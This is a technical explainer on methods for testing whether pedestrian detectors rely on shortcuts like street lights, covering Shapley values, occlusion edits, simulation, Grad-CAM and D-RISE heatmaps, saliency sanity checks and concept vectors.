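If a detector uses both limbs and the street light, its score may fall only slightly when either is removed, because it can still use the other. Suppose its average score is 0 with neither feature, 0.6 with only the limbs, 0.5 with only the light and 0.9 with both. Erasing the light from the full image lowers the score by 0.3, and erasing the limbs instead lowers it by 0.4. These drops add up to 0.7, although the two features together raised the score by 0.9.

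Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole 0.9 among the features. Each feature's share is the average improvement it brings when the features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to limbs | Credit to light |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs first, then light | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Light first, then limbs | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
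| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.5** | **0.4** |

The credits now add up to 0.9. *PCEvE* (2024) applied the same definition to parts of an image, measuring how much each part adds on average across all combinations of the other parts.

Averaging also loses information that matters for safety. Another detector might score 0 with neither feature, 0.1 with limbs only, 0 with the light only and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.5 for limbs and 0.4 for the light, but it would miss nearly every pedestrian on an unlit road. With two features there are only four scores, so a tester can report them all.

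The four versions also allow a test of rank order. An image with a pedestrian and no light should always score higher than one with a light and no pedestrian. The detector in the table passes on average, by 0.6 to 0.5. Shetty and colleagues applied a test of this kind to a classifier for 80 kinds of everyday object. In 34% of cases, the classifier gave a lower score when some other object was erased than when the target itself was erased. For computer mice, this happened in more than 90% of cases, although the classifier did very well on mice by the usual measure. It also gave a higher score for "person" to a picture with a kite and no person than to one with the person and no kite.

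### Shapley values for body parts

The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so testing every combination of 14 body parts would require 2¹⁴ = 16,384 edited images of each pedestrian. Kernel SHAP, one of the methods Sielemann and colleagues used on traffic signs, estimates Shapley values from a sample of these images. It fits a linear model in which each visible part adds a fixed amount to the score, and it gives the most weight to images with nearly all or nearly none of the parts visible. With 14 parts, an image that shows one part gets 924 times as much weight as an image that shows seven.

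Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to pedestrian detectors in *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*. They used an existing program, BodyPix, to divide each pedestrian into 24 parts, which they merged into 14, 10 or 6. They gave each part a presence value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (fully visible). They hid a part by covering it with noise resembling either the whole image or the neighbouring parts, or by painting it over to match its surroundings.

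They scored each detection by multiplying its confidence c by how well the detected box P fits the labelled box G:

q = c · 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

The vertical bars stand for area and P ∩ G is the overlap. If two boxes of equal size overlap by 80% and the confidence is 0.9, q is 0.72. A detector that still finds the person but draws the box around only half of them therefore gets a lower score.

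Kernel SHAP either shows a part or hides it. Günder and colleagues also tried a version that allows partial visibility. It gives each part a visibility between 0 (hidden) and 1 (fully shown), drawn from a distribution concentrated near those two values. The average is 0.67, because a detector finds almost nothing when too much of the person is missing. This version gave stable results with about 64 edited images per pedestrian, while Kernel SHAP needed more and in some cases did not stabilise.

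The detector was a RetinaNet, a common design, trained on street images from the EuroCity Persons dataset. Across 98 pedestrians, the torso and the face contributed most to its detections. It evidently used people's bodies, but not mainly their limbs. If it depends strongly on faces, it might do worse on people seen from behind.

The contributions depended on how the researchers hid the body parts. The torso counted for much more when they covered it with noise than when they painted it over, and there is no independent way to know which figure is right. BodyPix works poorly on small figures, so the 98 pedestrians were among the largest in the dataset, and the results may not apply to distant people. Since every feature in the analysis was a body part, the analysis could not have revealed a reliance on street lights.

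### Covering half a pedestrian

In *Semantically grounded explainability for pedestrian detection using anatomical proportions and grid-based visualization*, Galdi and Giot (2026) covered larger regions. They tested a Cascade Mask R-CNN, a multi-stage detector, trained on photographs of crowds. The test images came from P-DESTRE, a set of drone recordings of people on university campuses. They divided each labelled box into regions based on classical body proportions, then filled one region at a time with its average colour.

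| Region covered | Share of the person's height | Average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.5% | 57.4% |
| Head | top 1/8 | 82.0% | 55.1% |
| Legs below the knee | bottom 1/4 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| Lower body | bottom 1/2 | 68.4% | 49.7% |
| Upper body | top 1/2 | 35.3% | 30.2% |

Average precision combines recall, the share of pedestrians found, with the rate of false alarms. Covering the upper half of the body lowered average precision by 51.3 points, nearly three times as much as covering the equally large lower half. Covering only the head produced a small part of this drop, so the shoulders, arms and torso seem to matter more, or the detector may rely on one part of the upper body when another is covered. A heatmap for the same detector, however, highlighted mainly the legs.

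Some of the loss may come from how the test counts successes. If the detector draws a box around only the visible half of a person, the box may fit the full label too poorly to count, and the test records both a miss and a false alarm. This could help explain why precision, the share of boxes that are correct, fell from 90% to 60% when the upper half was covered, but it does not explain why covering the lower half had much less effect. The view from a drone also differs from that from a car.

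Using images taken from a car, Henriksson and colleagues also found the upper body more important. But *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found the opposite with real obstructions, comparing people with hidden and visible joints across several detectors designed to detect pedestrians.

| Evidence | Upper body hidden | Lower body hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drone images, half of the person filled with one colour | average precision down 51.3 points | average precision down 18.1 points |
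| Car images, with a pasted cardboard box or brick wall | 8.3% of detections lost | 1.0% of detections lost |
| Real obstructions | 12.2 points more misses | 21.1 points more misses |

The detectors may really differ, but people behind real obstacles also differ from other people in the dataset. Someone whose knees are hidden is often standing behind a parked car, which may also hide the hips and feet, and the person may be farther away. The edited images avoid this problem because they show the same people with and without the obstruction, but they look less natural.

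Detection depends on how much of a person is hidden as well as which part. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) tested seven general-purpose detectors on 820 pedestrians in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, estimating how much of each body was hidden. Detections generally began to fall markedly once more than half the body was hidden, though RetinaNet's began to do so at about 30%. For three of the detectors, they also compared results for people with visible and hidden heads and found no special reliance on the head.

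Gilroy and colleagues also show why a tester has to count false alarms. Two fast detectors still found people who were up to 60% hidden, but they raised roughly 100 times as many false alarms as some slower detectors.

### Simulation and testing by attribute

Researchers don't need to erase anything from simulated images, and the simulator already records where everything is. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes tests in CARLA, a free driving simulator. The researchers moved a pedestrian around a scene, kept everything else fixed, and recorded how accurately a network marked the pedestrian's pixels. The network was more accurate when the pedestrian was closer, as expected, but at the same distance it was also more accurate on one side of the scene than the other. They call this approach semantic testing because it breaks down the results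 by attributes that people can name, such as position or clothing.

A low score for one attribute may be due to another. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, found that their network marked two CARLA characters, numbers 9 and 23, poorly. They paired each appearance of a weak character with the most similar appearance of a strong one, matching distance, how much of the character was visible, size and position. The scores measure the overlap between the marked and the true pixels, from 0 to 1.

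| Comparison | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Character 4 against character 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| Character 4 against character 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |

Character 9 had mostly appeared in difficult situations, so adding more training images of it would probably have wasted effort. Character 23 was difficult in itself, perhaps because the training data contained only half as many examples of it as of the best character. The analysis left out pedestrians that the network missed completely, which are the ones a car is most likely to hit.

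Matching would also work for street lights. A tester could pair pedestrians near a light with equally large, visible and bright pedestrians elsewhere, and compare the detector's scores without editing the images. But as Gannamaneni and colleagues point out, nobody can label every attribute that might matter, so the pairs may still differ in an unlabelled one.

Simulation has its own drawbacks. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), pedestrians in CARLA can move differently between runs with the same settings, so the tester must freeze the scene to compare pairs. One run took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found only 50 pedestrian characters, with little scope for changing them. More seriously, a detector may respond to rendered street lights differently from real ones.

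In return, a simulator could in principle hide a lamp post and keep its light, which is exactly the comparison needed at night.

### More natural edits

Jain and colleagues propose removing part of an image by leaving out patches instead of painting over them. This is possible with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set. The predictions of the transformer they tested mostly stayed the same when the missing patches were irrelevant. The method does not work with networks that need a complete image, and square patches do not follow the outline of a leg.

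Filling everything around an object with a blank colour also has side effects. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested networks that search for images of the same object. When a search failed after this edit, the network's internal description of the object most resembled its descriptions of plain backgrounds, so the blank colour had become part of that description. The paper's measure of reliance on context changed little with the type of fill, which is more reassuring than the torso results of Günder and colleagues. But the edit harmed results for small objects far more than for large ones, and distant pedestrians appear small in images.

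Generative editing, which fills the gap with invented but plausible scenery, gives more natural results, but they need some checking. Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate the output of three editing tools for realism and completeness. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40.

An editing tool may also leave traces that people overlook but a network detects, so the choice of tool could affect the result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and models describe scenes with missing objects, repeated its experiment with an editing tool of a different design, and its main finding held. In the indoor and outdoor scenes that Shetty and colleagues tested, most removals had little effect on most other objects, and a few had large effects. They argue that if the network had been responding to traces of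 editing, every removal should have had an effect.

The most natural pair of images is two photographs, one with the object and one without it. For *ObjectDrop* (2024), professional photographers put a camera on a tripod, took a picture, removed an object and took another. They collected 2,500 pairs this way to train an editing tool. A tester could not remove a real street light, but could photograph the same person with and without a dummy post beside them.

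A group-balanced test set uses ordinary photographs, with equal numbers for each combination of pedestrian and street light. Finding the rare combinations takes a lot of searching. In the invented data, only 5% of pedestrians have no street light nearby, so collecting 250 of them requires searching through about 5,000 pedestrians. If the detector finds 95% of those 250, the margin of error is still about ±2.7 percentage points.

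The groups may also differ in ways other than the light. Shetty and colleagues checked their result about cars on 407 unedited photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored 0.67 for sidewalks in photographs with cars and 0.40 in those without. This agrees with the result from the edited images, but sidewalks may also be harder to recognise in places without cars.

### Features that nobody suspects

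A street often has several street lights, and erasing one leaves the others. Panda and colleagues describe a similar case where a person on a crossing and two red lights all give a car reason to stop. Removing any one of them may barely change the driving model's output, even if the model uses all three. The tester can erase every street light at once, but has to know to treat them as a group. Shapley values cover such combinations only if someone has listed the features.

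Panda and colleagues' results were also unstable. When they repeated the test with different random numbers, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. Their driving model chooses its routes partly at random, so the problem is probably less serious for a detector that always gives the same output for the same image. Because of this instability, their strangest result, a scene in which a tennis racket had the most influence, may be noise.

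Panda and colleagues removed every object that an automatic detector could find, which reduces the need to guess what matters. But such a detector finds only the kinds of object it has learned. The widely used COCO categories include traffic lights, fire hydrants and parking meters but not street lights, so an automatic test based on them would never erase a street light.

Other possible shortcuts, such as the grain of the image at night, the height of the camera or the colour of artificial light, have no outline to cut around. Heatmaps made with random masks don't require anyone to choose a feature in advance, but someone still has to recognise what the highlighted region shows.

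## Do heatmaps reveal what the detector relies on?

A tester doesn't need to suspect street lights to make a heatmap, also called an attribution map, so in principle the map could reveal a shortcut that nobody would have thought to edit out of the images.

### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced a common method for making such maps. It uses the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position. The output of this layer is a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. For each grid A_k, the method calculates how much the score for a class would rise if the values in the grid rose, and averages this over the grid to get a weight α_k. The heatmap is

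L = max(0, Σ α_k·A_k),

where taking the maximum with zero keeps only the regions that raise the score.

Grad-CAM is fast, but it requires access to the network's internals, and its maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the maps had 14 × 14 cells. On a driving image 1,920 pixels wide, each cell of such a map would be about 137 pixels across, wide enough to contain both a distant pedestrian and a lamp post.

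Detectors add another difficulty because they return many boxes, and a tester usually wants to explain just one. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the detector YOLOv3 in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). The maps highlighted all objects of similar kinds instead of the evidence for one person.

### D-RISE

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues proposed D-RISE instead, which needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It extends a method for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018).

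The tester chooses a target box to explain. A program makes thousands of random masks. For each mask, it draws a small grid, typically 16 × 16, and switches each cell on with probability ½. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smooths the edges and shifts the result by a random amount. Multiplying the image by the mask blacks out roughly half the image.

The detector runs on every masked image and returns a set of candidate boxes. The program scores how closely each candidate j resembles the target t:

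s = IoU(L_t, L_j) · cos(P_t, P_j) · O_j.

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes L share, divided by the total area they cover. The cosine compares their class probabilities P, and O_j is the detector's confidence that the candidate contains any object at all. Because the three terms are multiplied, a candidate scores well only if it does well on all of them. The best score among the candidates becomes the weight w_i of mask M_i, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks:

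H = Σ w_i·M_i.

A pixel gets a high value if the detector tended to find the target when that pixel was visible. Running YOLOv3 with 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per image.

A heatmap can be made for any box, including one the detector missed. In one example, YOLOv3 failed to detect a backpack, but the heatmap for the missing box highlighted the straps. A tester could make a heatmap for a pedestrian missed on an unlit road to see whether the detector responded to the person at all.

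### What the weighted sum hides

The two invented detectors from the discussion of Shapley values can show what D-RISE measures. Each scores 0 with neither limbs nor light and 0.9 with both. The robust detector scores 0.6 with only the limbs and 0.5 with only the light. The lamp-dependent detector scores 0.1 with only the limbs and 0 with only the light.

Suppose each mask shows or hides the limbs and the light independently, with probability ½. A region's value is the average score over the masks that show it. For the robust detector, the value of the limbs is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. The value of an irrelevant patch of sky is the average score over all four combinations of limbs and light, shown or hidden.

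| Detector | Limbs | Street light | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Lamp-dependent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In both rows, the limbs are 0.25 above the sky and the light is 0.20 above it. Programs usually rescale heatmaps so that the colours run from the lowest value to the highest, which would make these two maps look identical. A tester would see that both detectors use the light, but could not tell that one of them needs it.

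### A planted shortcut in a detector

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues also tested whether D-RISE could expose a known shortcut. In the training images, they added a coloured dot to the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant and to the top right corner of the box around every stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on these images. On test images without dots, the detector's average precision was lower by a relative 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When they moved a dot onto the background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the heatmap highlighted the dot.

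They also cropped the maps of many hydrants to their boxes and averaged them. The average map had a conspicuous spot in the top left corner, which might have alerted someone who didn't know about the dots. But averaging worked here because the dot was always in the same place relative to the box. Street lights stand on either side of pedestrians and at different distances, so averaging would spread them into a faint blur.

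Averaging the heatmaps of a normally trained detector in the same way showed that it used taps to find sinks and mainly the upper body to find people. Taps are a real contextual cue for sinks, which the researchers noticed only after looking at the maps.

### Deletion curves

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model relies on, even if that isn't the object itself. In *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the road, so it would fail a test of whether the hottest part of the map falls on the car, because that test assumes that the model relies on what it should.

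They proposed a deletion curve instead. The tester removes pixels from the image a few at a time, starting with those the map rates highest, and records the model's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve.

One of the two tests can show a large difference between heatmap methods when the other shows almost none. In the comparison by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, the hottest point fell inside the object's box 97% of the time with D-RISE and 73% of the time with a simpler method. The two methods' deletion areas were nearly equal, at 0.044 and 0.046.

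Deletion edits the image, so the detector may respond to the holes as well as to the missing content. The area also depends on the score before any deletion. If one detection starts at 0.9 and another at 0.3, and both scores fall to zero in a straight line over the same range, the areas are 0.45 and 0.15. One map then seems three times as faithful as the other, although both detections lose their score at the same relative rate.

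### Comparing pedestrians from two datasets

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied D-RISE to an unchanged YOLOv8s detector on PIE and JAAD, two datasets of video recorded from cars. The audit covered 300 detected pedestrians from each dataset, with 100 in each third of the detector's confidence range. The score was the overlap between boxes multiplied by the confidence.

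| Confidence group | PIE, starting score | PIE, deletion area | JAAD, starting score | JAAD, deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.229 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.434 | 0.063 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.161 |

A smaller area is supposed to mean a more faithful map, but the area also tends to rise with the detector's starting score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. Dividing each area in the table by its starting score removes most of the trend, giving 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 for PIE and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22 for JAAD. The smaller areas for the pedestrians the detector is least sure about therefore may not mean that their maps are more faithful.

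Comparing lit and unlit pedestrians would have the same problem. Darkness lowers the detector's confidence, which shrinks the area, so the heatmaps from dark roads would look more faithful even if they were not.

Florez-Zela therefore sorted the pedestrians into five bins by starting score and compared the datasets within each bin. In the three central bins, the areas for PIE were still larger, by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. These gaps are sizeable, since the average area over all 600 pedestrians was 0.112. The two extreme bins showed no significant difference. The same detector and method can therefore give less faithful heatmaps on one dataset than on another, so a team should check its heatmaps again on each new dataset.

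These results don't show whether the detector used shortcuts. A deletion curve measures how well a map ranks pixels by their effect on the detector's output, whatever the pixels depict, so a detector that relied on street lights could get an excellent result if the map highlighted the lights. The gap between the datasets could also come from differences in image quality, lighting or how much of each person was visible.

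The audit would probably also have missed street lights. To save computation, Florez-Zela cropped each image to the pedestrian's box plus one box width or height on every side, and a heatmap cannot highlight anything outside the crop. For a person 1.7 metres tall, the crop ends about 3.4 metres above the ground, and most street lamps hang higher than that.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

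A more basic check is whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new maps. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. A map that looks the same after either change cannot help find a fault in the network.

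Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. People find such maps convincing because the maps trace the object's outline.

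Failing a sanity check does not always show that a heatmap method is unreliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified test in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. They rated maps from four gradient-based methods by eye, using 15 detections. All four methods did well with EfficientDet-D0, but two did badly with Faster R-CNN, partly because its maps contained a checkerboard pattern even when the weights were random. A tester therefore has to repeat the check for each combination of detector and method. D-RISE passed a similar check in its original paper, where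 random weights made the maps unintelligible.

### When the tester does not know what to look for

A heatmap can pass these checks by depending on the network's weights and still fail to expose a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They linked one class in the training images to an artefact, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They kept a classifier as "spurious" only if adding the artefact to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For the "normal" comparison classifiers, the figure was below 10%.

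The table gives the visual similarity between heatmaps for the hand X-rays, where 1 means identical. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
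| Spurious against normal model, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When a tester knows about the tag and chooses images that contain it, the maps highlight it. But they also highlight the tag, only somewhat less, when the model ignores it. For dog breeds, the gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

The last row covers a tester who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both models, so nothing would look wrong. The other methods gave fairly different maps, but a tester with only one model would have nothing to compare them with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a tester who knew about it.

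Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first uses the concept vectors discussed in the next section to measure how sensitive an answer is to a concept that the tester names and illustrates with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the tester checked for them, and raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it did not detect the blur. If the tester checked only medically relevant concepts, the results for the spurious and normal models were too similar to reveal the fault. The second ranks the training images by their influence on an answer, and it helped only if the tester started from an image containing the artefact.

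Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who were not warned about artefacts, the median rating of the spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with either kind, so explanations made people more cautious but did not make them reject it. Among people who were warned, those shown concept scores rated it 2. Those shown heatmaps rated it 3 and the normal model 4, but their rating of the spurious model did not differ significantly from that of people shown no explanation.

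These experiments used classifiers and older methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagreed with their conclusion. It proposed another way to evaluate explanations when the artefact is unknown, and argued that some explanations may be effective. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) starts from a wrong answer rather than a suspected artefact. It finds the training images that did most to cause the error and highlights the responsible pixels in them. As the researchers added a small patch to more of the training images for one class, a larger share of the highlighted pixels fell on the patch.

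### A bright street light is only a hypothesis

More recent work has confirmed the problem of false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. A pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first setting, on half of each in the second, so it carried no information, and on none of the training images in the third. The networks from the first setting learned the shortcut. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

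The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. In all three settings, the watermarked area got about twice as much heat per pixel as the rest of the image when the watermark was present, and about an average amount when it was absent. Across the five methods tested, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in heat, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. For some methods, reversing the numbers that encode light and dark made the watermark colder than its surroundings.

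In a well-known example, one of these methods had highlighted a watermark in photographs of horses. The classifier may well have used the watermark, but the heatmap alone could not have shown that it did.

A lit street lamp stands out at night, so some heatmap methods might highlight it even if the detector ignores it. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or D-RISE. D-RISE should be less prone to this error because it measures how the detector's output changes when parts of the image are hidden, and hiding a lamp that the detector ignores should not change the output. But blacking out a lamp alters a night image far more than blacking out dark sky, so the detector may respond to the alteration itself.

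Even if the detector does rely on the lamp, it may not be using it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may use an uninformative feature to correct for its effect on other features. For example, a detector could use the lamp to judge how strongly a person is lit, without treating it as a sign that someone is there. The tester can check this with the counterfactual edits described earlier. If adding a lamp above an empty pavement raises the pedestrian score, a shortcut is the more likely explanation.

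### Heat on the pedestrian does not prove the use of limbs

A heatmap concentrated on the pedestrian does not show that the detector relies on limbs, because the box also contains the torso, the face, clothing and some background. The masks are often too coarse to separate these. In Florez-Zela's audit, an 8 × 8 grid covered a crop three times as tall as the person, so the whole body was less than three cells high and the legs took up little more than one.

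Finer masks would help, but they would still only show where the evidence is. Heat on the legs could mean that the detector responds to their shape, to the texture of trousers or to the way a lamp lights them from above. In the last case, the detector would depend on artificial light even though all the heat on the map was on the person.

The D-RISE score also depends on both the position of the box and the detector's confidence. The feet mark the lower edge of the box, so hiding them may reduce the overlap without reducing the detector's confidence that it has found a person. In an example from Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, the map highlighted an umbrella's handle because the handle had made the box too large. A tester can separate the two effects by making one map for confidence and another for overlap.

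A weak dependence on the street light may also be hard to see. If covering the person lowers the score from 0.9 to 0 and covering the light lowers it to 0.8, the light will appear as a faint patch next to a bright one. Yet a loss of 0.1 can push a doubtful detection below the braking threshold.

Heatmaps can also conflict with direct tests. In Galdi and Giot's drone study, the heatmap highlighted mainly the legs, but covering the upper body hurt detection more.

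### Combining many maps

Testers often look at only a handful of maps, so they can easily miss an occasional shortcut. If a detector relies on street lights in 5% of images, a tester who inspects 20 maps has a 36% chance of seeing none of those cases. Combining thousands of maps makes rare patterns easier to find, provided the method does not average them away.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that combining heatmaps can hide shortcuts that change position or appear in only some images. It sorts the maps into groups with similar patterns, then alters the highlighted regions to see whether the model's performance changes. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled segments and tabulates the heat on each kind of segment. This method detected shortcuts present in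 only a small fraction of images. It suits street scenes because it adds up the heat on street lights wherever they stand, but the program that labels the segments must have a category for street lights.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare three networks. For street lights, these would be the detector under test, a balanced detector trained on data where lights and pedestrians are unrelated, and a network trained to recognise street lights. For each network, the method ranks image regions by their typical heat. The tester has evidence of a shortcut if the tested detector's ranking is more similar to the street-light network's ranking than the balanced detector's ranking is.

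The comparison should also cancel some of the bias towards bright objects, since a lamp is equally bright for all three networks. But the tester must already suspect street lights and have labels for them. Achara and colleagues also tested the method on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans, where each feature stays in roughly the same place. A fixed grid of regions would work less well for street lights, because their position varies from image to image.

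In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) come closer to finding shortcuts that nobody has listed. They trained classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. They kept the most influential tenth of each recording, had six AI models describe it in words, and had a language model extract the recurring concepts. Four of the five classifiers had learned a shortcut, and the method identified three of these shortcuts, including the use of laughter to recognise applause. For the fourth, the use of wind to recognise birds, it produced only the vague phrase "continuous sound".

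The method also listed "beep" and "crowd noise" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. Both probably came from other sounds in the recordings, so a person still had to decide which concepts were suspicious. A version for driving images could describe the regions that heatmaps highlight around thousands of pedestrians. If "street lamp" appeared on the list, the tester would know what to erase.

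## Does the network encode limbs and street lights as concepts?

Heatmaps show only where in an image a detector's evidence lies, so researchers also look for concepts inside the network, an approach called concept analysis. A tester takes images in which people have labelled the legs, records the activations in a middle layer, and checks whether the tester can locate the legs from those activations. If so, the network encodes the concept "leg". The network uses the concept only if changing the concept inside the network would change the output, and checking this takes a different kind of test.

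### Single units

Each of the small grids of activations that Grad-CAM combines is the output of one filter. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, looks for a single filter whose grid matches the labels. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the procedure. The tester keeps only the filter's strongest activations, which gives a mask M(x) for each image x. The tester then enlarges this mask to the size of the image and compares it with the labelled mask L(x):

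IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

This is the same intersection over union (IoU) that D-RISE uses for boxes, but calculated from pixel totals over all the images. If a filter's masks cover 30,000 pixels, the labelled legs cover 20,000 and the two share 10,000, the IoU is 10,000/40,000 = 0.25.

A filter can be labelled "leg" with much less overlap. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the original threshold was only 0.04. In the example, an overlap of 2,000 pixels would be enough, even though 28,000 of the filter's 30,000 pixels would not be on a leg.

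### Concept vectors

Networks tend to spread a concept over many filters, and one filter often responds to several concepts. Net2Vec, a method by Fong and Vedaldi, therefore combines all the filters in a layer. At each place p on the grid, their activations form a list of numbers a_p. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant:

z_p = v·a_p + b.

The classifier labels the place "leg" if z_p is positive. Its weights v form the concept vector, which points in the direction in which activations become more leg-like. Researchers call this kind of small classifier a linear probe, and they call the images used to fit it probe images.

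To find the vector for "leg", a tester collects street images and marks the pixels that belong to legs. The tester then runs the trained detector on the images and stores the activations of one layer, without changing the detector's weights. An algorithm adjusts v and b until the classifier's masks match the marked legs as closely as possible. The tester then calculates the classifier's IoU on images not used for fitting. A high IoU on these images means that the layer contains information about legs. The method needs little data, because the classifier has few weights to learn and every position on the grid is a training example.

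The restriction to linear classifiers matters because a powerful enough classifier could find legs in the activations of a network that merely copied its input. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that an image contains all the information about its legs, since people can label them by looking at it. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to find legs, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to identify them.

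Kim and colleagues introduced a related method, concept activation vectors, which fits one classifier to the whole layer and tests only whether the concept appears somewhere in the image. This method needs simpler labels, but it cannot show where the leg is.

### Body parts at different sizes

Net2Vec at first worked badly for parts of objects, with an average IoU below 0.05. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, confirmed this and noted that a classifier could score as much by labelling every pixel as part of the concept. Part of the remedy was a loss that measures overlap directly,

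1 − 2·Σ M·P / (Σ M + Σ P),

where M is 1 on labelled pixels and 0 elsewhere, and P is the classifier's output between 0 and 1. The classifier gains nothing under this loss from the huge number of background pixels that it gets right easily.

With this and some other changes to the training, Schwalbe looked for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet and VGG16, two older image classifiers, and in Mask R-CNN, an object detector trained on COCO. The labels also came from COCO, where annotators had marked people's joints. Schwalbe drew lines between the joints to mark arms and legs, and drew dots to mark the smaller parts.

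The vectors found body parts well in all three networks, except for hands and feet in the two classifiers. Mask R-CNN did clearly better than the others, and later layers generally did better than early ones. The vectors were also related in a sensible way. To compare two vectors, Schwalbe used their cosine similarity,

cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v|·|w|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Legs were most similar to feet and arms to hands, while eyes differed most from the other parts.

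A detector might still use one code for the legs of nearby people and another for the legs of distant people. To check this, Schwalbe estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between their joints, then grouped people by size. Three groups (far, middle and close) had enough examples of every body part, with more than 10,000 for training and 300 for testing.

The scores alone could not answer the question, because IoU penalises errors on small objects more heavily. In the images given to Mask R-CNN, the smallest people were about 80 pixels tall, and the lines marking their legs were 2 pixels wide. If a layer's grid has cells 16 pixels wide, a prediction one cell wide covers mostly background and scores at most about 0.13. For a person 400 pixels tall, the line is 10 pixels wide and the maximum score is about 0.63. Schwalbe found no differences between the groups beyond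 those this effect would produce.

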